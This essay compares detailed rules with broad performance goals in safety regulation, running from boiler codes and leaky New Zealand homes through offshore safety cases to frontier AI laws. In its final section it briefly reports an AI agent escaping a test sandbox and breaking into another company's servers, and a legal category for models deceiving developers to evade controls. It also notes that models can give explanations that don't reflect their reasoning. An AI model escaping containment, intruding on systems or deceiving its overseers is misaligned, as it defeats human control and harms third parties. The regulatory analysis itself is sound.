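Engineers can test a boiler before anyone relies on it, which doctors can't do with a diagnosis. This should make it easier to write specific rules for engineering than for medicine, and the American boiler code is probably the best-known success of such rules. But since the 1980s, regulators of buildings, oil platforms and small aircraft have replaced detailed rules with broad goals. The results ranged from a national housing crisis to an apparent improvement in safety.

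### A detailed code for boilers

In March 1905 an old boiler temporarily back in service exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It flew through three floors and the roof, and the factory collapsed. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) reports more than 2,000 American boiler explosions between 1880 and 1890, or about four a week. Inspections were haphazard, and operators regularly turned up the pressure.

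The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began planning a boiler code in 1911 and published it in 1914–15. ASME calls it the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers. The code was very specific, and even gave a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler's shell could be used. An engineer multiplied the strength of the steel by the thickness of the plate and the efficiency of the joint, divided by the shell's radius, and divided again by a safety factor of five. A half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint 80 percent as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches would burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so the limit was about 147.

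Boilers suited this kind of rule because manufacturers had begun mass-producing them, so one formula could cover thousands of similar products. Kaplow's cost comparison favours rules in such cases. The safety factor also left room for mistakes in the formula. But ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes objections from railroad managers who wanted different inspection requirements and from a Philadelphia engineer who accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

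Boiler explosions are now rare in the United States, but the code isn't the only reason. When it came out, there was no system for applying it uniformly, as ASME's president recalled at its centenary. The society had to build one with state authorities and, after 1919, with the National Board, which represents boiler inspectors. Steel also improved, and welding replaced rivets. Electric motors replaced many factory steam engines, so part of the fall in explosions may only reflect fewer boilers. Estimating the code's effect fairly would require yearly explosion rates per boiler from states that adopted it at different times.

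### Why New Zealand's new houses leaked

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed building rules with performance goals, and the new code took effect in January 1993. The code required walls to keep out water but let builders decide how. The government wanted to encourage innovation. It also let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve and inspect buildings.

*Best Practice Regulation* (Mumford, 2011) describes two ways builders could comply. They could follow an "acceptable solution", usually one of the old detailed standards, which worked as a safe harbour. Or they could propose an "alternative solution", and the council had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to think it met the code. But according to the trade magazine Building Today, the original acceptable solution for exterior walls covered three types of cladding only nominally and did not effectively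 cover windows.

A new Mediterranean style of house then became popular. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, describes homes with balconies and no eaves to keep rain off the walls. Their smooth cladding often sat directly against the timber frame, without a gap for water to drain. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand's wind drove rain into cracks and joints, the water couldn't get out, and the frames rotted.

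The approval system missed the danger for several reasons. Nobody seems to have formally assessed the risks of the new cladding, and Mumford found that officials tended to give innovations the benefit of the doubt. The NZ Herald reported that some claddings accredited in other countries performed badly in New Zealand's weather. The architect Don Bunting reports that nobody tested the newer claddings on timber frames against wind and water until a committee worked on the acceptable solution for exterior walls.

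Committees of technical experts had written the old standards, mostly by making small changes to methods that builders already used. Now councils, certifiers, designers and builders had to judge unfamiliar combinations of materials, and Mumford concludes that they lacked the expertise. There was also no reliable system for learning from early failures. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also cites weak feedback among local authorities, which meant one council could keep approving a design while buildings that used it were already rotting in another council's area.

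A leaking wall clearly failed to meet the code's goal. Building Today argues that no leaky building complied with the code, and Mumford agrees that buildings damaged by leaks broke it. But an inspector looking at a new house couldn't see whether its frame would be rotten in five years, and the code didn't ensure that anyone could predict this.

### Who paid for the leaky homes

Responsibility was also unclear. A 2009 government review found that many designers thought builders were responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought councils were. The courts could hold all of them liable, and each had to cover the share of anyone who couldn't pay. If repairs cost $250,000 and a court found the council 20 percent responsible, the council would normally owe $50,000. But if the builder and designer had gone out of business, it would owe the full $250,000.

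Councils could raise money through local taxes, so they were often the only party left to pay. In 2010, the Court of Appeal confirmed that councils owed homeowners a duty of care. The government then created a scheme in which it and participating councils each paid a quarter of approved repair costs if the owners agreed not to sue them. Taxpayers therefore paid part of the cost, although they had no part in choosing the cladding or approving the houses.

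In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 42,000 homes would fail and that dealing with them would cost NZ$11.3 billion, or about $269,000 each. Estimates of the number of homes ranged from 22,000 to 89,000. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* cites a higher cost of $33 billion, based on 110,000 homes. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that many people see the episode as "a canonical example of how not to implement performance-based regulation".

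Layton estimates that the reform cost $1.43 billion, compared with the $11.3 billion repair bill. Converting the bill to 1991 prices reduces it to $5.6 billion, and discounting future repairs at 8 percent a year reduces it to $1.9 billion. He also subtracts taxes and the cost of failures that would have happened under the old rules, and adds an amount for buildings other than homes. New Zealand put up buildings worth about $77 billion between 1993 and 2005, so he calculates that a productivity gain of about 1.8 percent could have covered the reform's cost.

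This calculation is too favourable to the reform, because Layton discounts the repairs but not the buildings. If construction was spread evenly over those years, discounting it the same way reduces the $77 billion to about $40 billion and raises the break-even point to about 3.5 percent. The calculation also leaves out illness caused by mould and stress. Still, he is right that the old rules wouldn't have prevented every leak. He cites Peter May, who studied the crisis in 2003 and thought the problems would still have arisen under the old rules, but that someone would very likely have caught them before they became a crisis.

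*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the system New Zealand adopted in 2004 as still performance-based but more conservative than the one it replaced. Councils now need accreditation, which involves an outside check of their technical competence, procedures and resources.

### How an offshore safety case works

Britain changed its approach to offshore safety after 167 of the 229 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform died in July 1988. Workers had restarted a pump after maintenance, and flammable condensate leaked from it and exploded. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, describe the earlier rules as prescriptive and say they encouraged a "compliance mentality". Companies that could satisfy the regulator by following the rules had little reason to study each platform's particular dangers.

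A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992, and operators finished implementing them in November 1995 (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*).

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is acceptably safe. The operator identifies what could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak near a source of heat, and estimates how likely it is and how many people it could kill. It then lists the equipment and procedures that prevent the accident or limit the harm. The operator must also explain how it will manage and audit safety, and show that the risks are "as low as is reasonably practicable".

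That last requirement is a principle, and applying it takes judgment. Suppose an extra shutdown valve would cut the yearly chance of a fire that kills 20 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over 20 years, it would save an expected 0.2 lives. If the valve costs £100,000, the operator would struggle to justify leaving it out. If it costs £50 million, the regulator would probably accept leaving it out. Between those figures, the answer depends on how much the operator should spend to save a life and on whether its estimate of the chance of a fire is accurate.

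The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, assesses the safety case, looking at the operator's management systems, auditing and reporting arrangements, and control of major hazards. An operator can't run an installation until HSE has accepted its case, whereas American meat processors can start work under a safety plan that no inspector has approved. The installation's operator must also update the case over the installation's life, and independent experts must check the equipment that matters most for safety.

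### Whether safety cases worked

Acheampong and colleagues studied accidental releases of oil and gas, which can lead to fires and explosions. Between 1992 and 2012, British installations had 4,294 releases, 192 of them major. After adjusting for factors such as an installation's age, location and water depth, the researchers found that releases fell by about 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40 percent in total.

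The timing makes it hard to credit safety cases with this drop. In year-by-year estimates, releases from 1996 to 2004 stay within 8 percent of the 1995 level. They fall clearly only from 2006, and by 2008 to 2010 are about 40 percent lower. (The estimate for 2011 is far out of line with the others.) The drop therefore came about ten years after the whole industry had safety cases. It fits better with an equipment maintenance programme that ran from 2004 to 2007, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Deepwater aftermath*. Safety cases may have helped that programme succeed, but the study can't separate their effects.

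The downward trend also stops being statistically significant once the analysis includes the oil price, which can affect how much companies spend on maintenance. The study has no data from before 1992, so it can't be used to compare the new system with the old one. The evidence is consistent with a benefit from safety cases, but it's much weaker than the industry's confidence in them would suggest.

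Critics worry that a safety case can become paperwork. An operator writes the argument for its own installation, so it has an incentive to start from the conclusion that the installation is safe and collect evidence to match. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, the year after its safety case was completed, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

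Safety cases can turn into box-ticking, much like the ritualism that Braithwaite and colleagues found in nursing homes, except that a safety case can be hundreds of pages long and few outsiders can tell whether its argument is sound. Prescriptive rules can have the same problem, as they seem to have done before Piper Alpha. But an assessor can at least challenge a safety case for missing a hazard, while an operator who has followed every prescriptive rule can say that nobody required anything more. The challenge works only if the assessor knows enough to spot what is missing, which matters for proposals to require safety cases for AI models.

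### Whether small aircraft got approved faster

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before a manufacturer can produce it for use in the United States. Its detailed rules for small aircraft were based on designs from the 1950s and 1960s, according to AOPA's *Understanding Part 23 rewrite*. Manufacturers using newer technology often had to request an exemption or special conditions written for their design, which took time.

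The FAA replaced those rules with performance goals that took effect in August 2017. For example, it condensed 32 rules on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one, which broadly requires instrument markings to be easy to see and to show clearly what they are for. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) aimed to get safety technology into aircraft sooner and reduce costs, without lowering the level of safety.

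Manufacturers still need a detailed method, called a means of compliance, for showing that a design meets each goal. They can propose their own, use the old rules, or use industry standards that the FAA has accepted. ASTM International, a private standards organisation, writes these standards through committees that include manufacturers and regulators. The FAA (2022) describes the standards as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying, which makes them a safe harbour.

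Approvals seem to have slowed at first. *Aviation Certification* (2020), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported that by July 2020 the FAA had not finished approving any completely new design under the performance goals, though it had approved 11 modifications to existing aircraft. New designs can take years under any system, but FAA staff and manufacturers said approvals could take longer than before.

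The delays came mainly from the means of compliance. The FAA accepted its first set of ASTM standards in May 2018 and no more until September 2020, while ASTM published four updates. One applicant waited two years for the FAA to approve its own method. No document showed which ASTM standard satisfied which goal, so applicants had to work it out themselves. Staff at one FAA office said an applicant had produced ten times as much documentation as the old rules would have required. Some staff and companies also went back to the old rules to make sure they hadn't missed anything.

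The FAA has since fixed many of these problems. In March 2022 it published a table linking the goals to the standards, and that June it published a guide to the new procedures. In March 2025 it told GAO that approval times under the new system had fallen. But the FAA was comparing later applications with earlier ones under the same system, so this doesn't show that approvals are faster than under the old rules.

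The FAA also reported that it hadn't issued any special conditions or exemptions for aircraft approved under the goals. This is weak evidence of success, because special conditions mostly exist to fill gaps in detailed rules. Once the FAA removed those rules, much of the same work probably moved into reviewing unusual means of compliance. The FAA said that too few of the new aircraft were flying for it to identify a safety trend.

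The results for the most innovative aircraft were mixed. One air taxi developer told GAO that the new goals let it pursue approval sooner, and that it would otherwise have started in another country. But FAA staff disagreed about whether air taxis that take off vertically and then fly on wings counted as small airplanes. In April 2022, the agency decided to treat them as a special class instead, which surprised developers, according to Smart Cities Dive. DOT Office of Inspector General's *Regulatory Gaps and Lack of Consensus Hindered FAA's Progress* concluded that such disagreements had slowed the agency, although the FAA disputed this account of its discussions.

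The latest industry standards don't solve this problem. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which took effect on 18 November, says the standards are for traditional airplanes, "not for novel designs". Manufacturers with conventional designs have detailed instructions again, but those with a new kind of aircraft may still have to negotiate their own.

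### Why the results differed

The three moves to performance goals differed in at least four ways that could explain their results:

| | New Zealand homes | British offshore platforms | US small aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance | Councils and private certifiers, many lacking expertise | A national regulator | Federal specialists, with too little guidance at first |
| When failures become visible | Often years after approval | Small leaks give warnings before a disaster | In tests before approval, or later in service |
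| Feedback from failures | Weak | National records of releases | Accident data, but few new aircraft so far |
| Who pays when something goes wrong | Often the council or taxpayers | Mainly the operator | Mainly the manufacturer |

New Zealand did badly on all four, so we can't tell from its experience which mattered most. Comparing it with American aircraft regulation is more informative, because assessors in both countries struggled with open-ended goals. New Zealand's councils approved designs they didn't understand well enough, and homes rotted, while the FAA's staff held up designs they were unsure about, and manufacturers lost time. How assessors respond when they are unsure may therefore matter as much as how a goal is worded. Delay is usually the better mistake when a failure would be expensive or deadly, though it also keeps safer products off the market.

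Having someone who can pay for the harm helps only if that person can also prevent it. New Zealand's councils could pay, but the bills arrived years after they approved the houses, and by then the builders who chose the cladding had often disappeared. An offshore operator controls its own maintenance and has more to lose by skimping on it.

Regulators get feedback most easily when small failures are common. Britain's offshore regulator could learn from about 200 releases a year, very few of which led to disaster. Boiler inspectors could test a boiler under pressure before anyone used it. Officials in New Zealand had neither an early test nor a good record of minor leaks, so they discovered that their approvals were wrong only when thousands of homes needed repairs.

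### What engineering societies say about AI

Engineering societies have mostly applied their existing principles to AI. In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered a fictional engineer who used AI to draft a report on a pollutant and to help produce design documents for a client's groundwater system. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but only skimmed the designs. The client then found that the designs had some wrong dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

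The board decided that using AI for the designs wasn't unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the work. This long-standing principle requires engineers to direct and properly review any work they approve. The board also criticised the engineer for giving the client's private information to the AI tool without permission. But it found no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it. Some American courts have stricter disclosure rules.

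This approach works well for errors a competent engineer would notice, such as a missing safety feature. It helps less with a design that looks right but fails in a way no engineer has seen before, as New Zealand's walls did. The opinion also binds nobody directly. State licensing boards decide whether to discipline an engineer, and they may read "responsible charge" differently.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has written more detailed standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. IEEE 7000, from 2021, is process-based. It tells an organisation to identify the people a system will affect, find out what they value, turn those values into requirements and track them through the design. An organisation could follow every step and still build a harmful system, a weakness that safety cases share.

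IEEE 7001, from the same year, is closer to a performance-based standard. It sets out levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. At a low level, users might get a manual explaining how the system behaves, while at a higher one they could get the system to explain why it had just done something. An assessor can test whether a product reaches a given level, but the standard leaves others to decide which level a particular product needs.

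Both standards came out before ChatGPT, and an IEEE standard can stay active for ten years without revision. According to Namowitz, ASTM is expected to review its aircraft standards within five years, and even that may be slow for AI. The transparency standard could last longer than a list of approved techniques because it doesn't depend on how a system works. But a language model can give a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, so a test that checks only whether users get an explanation could pass a system that misleads them.

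## Why do principles accumulate rules, and which mixed designs have lasted?

ASTM soon filled in the FAA's broad goals for small aircraft with detailed standards. Lawyers and banks have been through similar cycles.

### How detail grows

Suppose a bar association tells its members to take "reasonable care" when using AI. A lawyer asks to upload a client's contract to a chatbot, and the association agrees as long as the provider doesn't keep the data. A second lawyer asks about a provider that keeps data for 30 days, and a third about one that keeps it but never lets its staff read it. Once the association has answered all three questions, it has written three rules, though it never decided to replace its principle.

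The lawyers ask because they would bear the consequences of a wrong guess. Black calls this "interpretive risk" and expects firms to demand more detail from a regulator to reduce it. Black argues that if the regulator punishes every mistake, its principles will turn into detailed rules.

Regulators also benefit from detail. An inspector who wants bigger fire doors can point to a rule that gives their size, but one who thinks a firm lacks a "safe system of work" has to win an argument. Regulators also save time by deciding a type of case once. The London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, AIM, had no written rule on how many shares a company must offer the public. Black reports that in practice the exchange wanted at least 10 percent. Regular advisers knew this, but a newcomer couldn't have learned it from the rules.

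Guidance tends to grow even when each addition is sensible, as it did for American nursing homes, because detail is harder to remove than to add. A new answer helps whoever asked for it, but withdrawing it later exposes everyone who has come to rely on it.

### From 32 Canons to the Model Rules

The American Bar Association adopted its first code of ethics, the Canons, in 1908. Most of the 32 Canons were very general, such as a call for "candor and fairness" towards courts and other lawyers. *In the Shadow of the Shrine* (Niehoff, 2008) describes the association at that time as a small voluntary group that wanted to distinguish its members from other lawyers, not to govern the whole profession.

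Most states then adopted the American Bar Association's Canons and began using them to punish misconduct. The Canons were too vague for this, and according to their preamble, lawyers had other duties "equally imperative, though not specifically mentioned". In 1922 the association gave a committee the power to issue opinions, according to the preface to its *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. The association eventually had 47 Canons and hundreds of opinions explaining them.

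In 1969 the association tried to separate ideals from requirements. Its new code had nine Canons, which served mainly as headings, followed by "Ethical Considerations" for lawyers to aspire to and "Disciplinary Rules" they had to obey. But the code let disciplinary bodies use the Considerations to interpret the Rules, and some courts decided that breaching a Consideration was enough to justify discipline. Robert Kutak, who chaired the commission that drafted the next version, complained that aspirational standards "too often" did "not remain aspirational".

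The Model Rules of 1983 dropped nearly all of the openly aspirational language, though Niehoff finds some ideals still mixed in with the binding rules. Lawyers who thought the new text was incomplete wrote separate, nonbinding creeds of professionalism. The Model Rules had more than fifty provisions with official comments, and the association amended the rules and comments 14 times by 2002, or about once every 16 months.

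This history is good evidence of how enforcement creates demand for detail. We don't know whether lawyers behaved better under the longer texts, because nobody measured their conduct under each one.

### English solicitors cut their rulebook

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, tried to reverse the growth in rules. Its 2011 code listed outcomes for solicitors to achieve, along with "indicative behaviours", examples of conduct that might show they had achieved them. Two years later, the Legal Services Board (2013), which oversees the SRA, found that the handbook still contained many rules without clear evidence to justify them.

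Before its rewrite, the SRA Handbook had a 30-page code of conduct and more than 400 pages of other rules, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Solicitors Regulation Authority to change "complex, onerous" Handbook*. The replacement, in force since November 2019, was planned at about 130 pages. Legal Futures' *SRA completes Handbook rewrite* reports that it included a seven-page code for solicitors and left out the indicative behaviours. This was the fourth change to the code in 12 years, according to *Gavin Irwin and Helen Lavery review the demise of the SRA Handbook* (2019).

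The page count exaggerates the reduction. The SRA's board paper *Implementing our new Standards and Regulations* (2019) describes new topic guides, checklists and case studies, and a website that shows guidance next to each rule. A cautious solicitor will probably read all of this material. Still, detail is easier to replace in guidance than in rules, and the SRA set up a regular cycle for reviewing its guidance.

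The SRA also acted less often on minor breaches. Letters of advice fell from 240 to 145 between two comparable periods, and fines from 55 to 38, while referrals to the disciplinary tribunal stayed about the same. But this happened in 2017–18, before the shorter code took effect, and the likely cause was a new enforcement policy. A regulator may therefore be able to calm the people it oversees without rewriting its rules.

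An independent evaluation, published in the SRA's *Standards and Regulations* (2024), surveyed 1,718 solicitors. About 71 percent said they were trusted to use their professional judgment under the rules to a great or reasonable extent, and only 19 percent found the rules very burdensome. Complaints to the SRA hadn't risen significantly. These results are encouraging, but solicitors have an interest in lighter rules, and clients often can't tell when they have received bad advice. Some solicitors missed the certainty of the old rules and worried that the SRA would interpret the new ones differently than they did. By June 2023 the SRA had consulted on amendments, partly because the profession wanted greater clarity.

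### Northern Rock and principles without supervision

A regulator can also keep its principles broad and then fail to apply them. In 2007 Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was promoting "more principles-based" regulation, although its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. Northern Rock, a bank it supervised, relied heavily on borrowing in financial markets as well as savers' deposits. When the bank could no longer borrow enough there, it needed emergency support, and in September its customers started the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

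About 18 months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision. It extended the time between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

*UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, published by Mondo Visione, lists four failings found by the FSA's internal auditors. Supervisors hadn't pressed the bank about the weakness in its business model, their managers hadn't checked their work properly, the FSA had assigned too few staff to the bank, and it hadn't made full use of the information it had. The auditors blamed the way staff had applied the FSA's approach, not the approach itself. The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles and added that better supervision might not have saved the bank.

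The FSA was judging itself, so its conclusion deserves some suspicion. Parliament's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* was harsher. It held the bank's directors mainly responsible for a "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

Neither finding shows that vague wording caused the failure. The FSA could have questioned the bank's strategy, but Lord Turner, the FSA's chairman, later told MPs that this wasn't seen as the regulator's function. In The Independent, he also described political pressure to be more "light touch". A principle depends on someone checking whether firms meet it, and the FSA didn't check rigorously enough.

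A numerical rule might have made the question unavoidable. International regulators later wrote one requiring banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of severe withdrawals. Yet banks in countries with more detailed rules failed too, and *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) observes that detailed rules "did not fare much better" in the crisis.

By March 2009, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, had become more sceptical of regulating by principles. Compliance Week reported him saying that principles do "not work with participants who have no principles". He also called it "illusory" to think the FSA could operate on principles alone, according to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009), and promised more intrusive supervision.

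### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which succeeded the FSA in consumer protection, returned to a broad principle in July 2023 with its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Three general supporting rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial goals. Under these rules, the FCA adds more specific outcomes, such as customers understanding what they buy, and a long guidance document.

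In March 2026 the FCA added more detail by publishing examples of good and poor ways to help customers understand products. It said the examples weren't new requirements but that firms should assess themselves against them (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement*, 2026). Firms may treat the examples as rules anyway, as can happen with bar associations' advisory opinions. Travers Smith (2026) reported that wealth managers were still unsure how far the Duty applied to them.

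The FCA has also removed old references, including some to an earlier programme called Treating Customers Fairly, according to its *Consumer Duty requirements review*. The FCA plans to decide by the end of 2026 whether the Duty should still cover firms' business with customers outside Britain.

The evidence on the Duty's effects is thin. Firms' second annual reports to their boards were better than their first, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026). In July 2026 the FCA still found firms that hadn't clearly defined a good or poor outcome, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026) reports. Six enforcement investigations were open in March, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View* (2026).

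All of this concerns what firms and the regulator do, and a firm could produce excellent reports without changing what it sells. There seems to be no published evaluation of whether customers pay less or buy fewer unsuitable products because of the Duty.

### Black's seven paradoxes

Black identified seven ways in which principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters want:

| Paradox | What supporters hope for | What can happen instead |
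|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | General wording leaves room for judgment | Regulators give it precise meanings that outsiders may not know |
| Communication | Plain language explains the purpose | Lawyers and regulators read it differently, and piles of guidance obscure it |
| Compliance | Firms find their own methods | Firms all adopt the same cautious ones |
| Enforcement | Regulators can punish misconduct that nobody foresaw | Weak enforcement makes principles empty, while harsh enforcement turns them into rules |
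| Internal management | Compliance staff gain influence | Weak compliance departments can't cope with the extra judgments |
| Ethics | Firms ask what is right | Firms ask what they can get away with |
| Trust | Principles build trust | Principles don't work unless some trust already exists |

Several of Black's examples come from Treating Customers Fairly, a single principle that the FSA explained in so many speeches and papers that firms feared they had missed something. They hired consultants, who sold many of them similar systems, and Black heard anecdotes of an "arms race" to buy the latest one.

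An invented example illustrates the ethical paradox. Suppose a bank expects to earn £5 million from a product that may be unfair to customers, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a £20 million penalty. The expected cost of the penalty is £2 million, so a bank that treats compliance as one more financial risk will sell the product. A clear ban would make it easier for the bank's lawyers to say no, though a bank could make the same calculation about breaking a rule.

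Black accepts that detailed rules don't necessarily avoid these problems. The paradoxes are mostly arguments supported by examples, not measurements of how often each problem occurs. They are useful as a checklist when a principle seems to be failing, since rewording the principle won't help if the cause is an overloaded compliance department.

### Four ways to mix rules and principles

Black concludes that regulators should use several types of norm together, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Mixed designs still fail, but in different ways:

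| Design | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| A principle with safe harbours | Everyone follows the safe harbour, even after it becomes outdated |
| Rules backed by an anti-avoidance principle | The regulator is afraid to use the principle, or uses it unpredictably |
| A stated objective with limited guidance | Questions and answers accumulate until the guidance is no longer limited |
| A stable law with technical annexes revised on a timetable | Revisions run late, or a new problem doesn't fit the annexes |

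The FSA cut its own money-laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from a group of financial trade associations. It also created safe harbours by "confirming" industry guidance. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could use it as a defence, but the FSA wouldn't treat departing from it as misconduct.

The money-laundering arrangement has lasted. The trade associations still update their guidance, and courts must consider whether a firm followed it. But most of the detail moved from the regulator to the industry, whose guidance runs to hundreds of pages. Having the industry write the detail can keep it practical, but firms may define their own duties too leniently.

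**Anti-avoidance principles.** In 2004 five Citigroup traders in London used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets but broke no specific rule, so the FSA relied on two principles requiring firms to act with due care and to manage their risks properly. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit.

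The mixture worked there because the FSA was willing to act on principles alone, which it had originally said it wouldn't do. An earlier regulator had raised no objection while firms missold pensions for years. When it later made them review those sales, it was accused of changing the rules retrospectively.

British tax law has included a principle aimed at avoidance since 2013. To prevent arbitrary use, the principle covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably consider reasonable, and officials must consult an independent panel before applying it. The panel published its first opinion in 2017. The design has lasted, but its safeguards make it slow, so it is better at deterring the worst schemes than at catching new ones quickly.

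The revenue standard American and international standard-setters issued together in 2014 is close to the "objectives-oriented" design the SEC recommended in 2003. Its stated objective is that companies must record revenue as they transfer goods or services to customers, in the amount they expect to receive. It also gives a five-step method for doing this.

The method replaced many rules for particular industries, but companies immediately had questions. The standard-setters created a group to discuss them, and FASB delayed the standard by a year and issued several amendments before it became mandatory. American accountants also set up 16 industry task forces to work out details. The objective and the five steps survived, but the guidance soon grew. Much the same happened with leases, where the old percentages returned as accepted guidance.

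**Timetabled annexes.** The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, lists harmful chemicals in annexes and sets schedules for cutting them. Governments must reassess these controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. If they decide to speed up the cuts for a listed chemical, the decision binds every member without each country having to ratify it.

The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1999. In 1990 governments agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. The world has since eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals the treaty controls.

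Responding to a different kind of problem took much longer. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Adding HFCs to the treaty required a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, and governments didn't agree on one until 2016.

Of the four examples, the Montreal Protocol did the most to prevent lag. Its members had to reassess the controls even if nobody was complaining, whereas FASB first turned down a crypto project because it saw too little demand. But the treaty had other advantages, including that there were fairly few producers and that industry could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. A timetable can make experts review a problem regularly, but they still need a workable solution to put in the annex.

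## How specific are today's frontier AI safety requirements?

California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident but doesn't specify how safe a model must be before release. New York, Illinois and the European Union follow much the same pattern. The deadlines and the criteria for what the laws cover are mostly rules, but developers largely decide what counts as adequate safety and define it in their own safety frameworks.

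### What the American state laws fix

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main extra duty for developers with annual revenue above $500 million is to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten topics. These include testing for dangerous capabilities, managing the risks of internal use, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

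The law names the topics, such as the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but leaves the substance to the developer. California Assembly analysts wrote that an earlier version "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". American meat processors similarly choose the limits in their own safety plans.

Once a large developer has a framework, the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each failure to follow it. This makes the developer's promises enforceable, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model for 30 days, and another promises "appropriate" outside testing. If both allow only 10 days, the company that promised 30 has clearly broken its framework, while the other can argue that 10 days was appropriate.

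The 15-day deadline is a rule, but it is less clear which incidents trigger it. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights, so a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone may not count. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

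A real case shows how hard this could be to apply. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into another AI company's servers. OpenAI announced the incident in July 2026. If nobody was hurt, the duty to report it would depend on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI, what the test was designed to provoke, and how much the episode raised the risk of catastrophe, and careful lawyers could disagree about each of these.

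The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027 and copies most of its text from California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting no later than when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. California's reporting period starts when they "discover" an incident, so a developer there might investigate for weeks before accepting that it had discovered one.

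New York first tried a principle about results. The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers then dropped the ban and relied on disclosure, rather than defining an unreasonable risk.

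Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, which begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, prepared before final passage, requires auditors to determine whether a developer has "substantially complied". They check that the developer's framework covers the required topics and that the developer follows it, but they don't have to decide whether the framework would keep risks low. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though the payment can't depend on the result.

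### What the European Union adds

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and broader duties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer can contest this but has to argue that its model is an exception, while the European Commission can add a model below the threshold if it makes the case for doing so.

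Most of the duties are principles. Developers must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and provide "adequate" cybersecurity. But the deadline for notifying the Commission is fixed at two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

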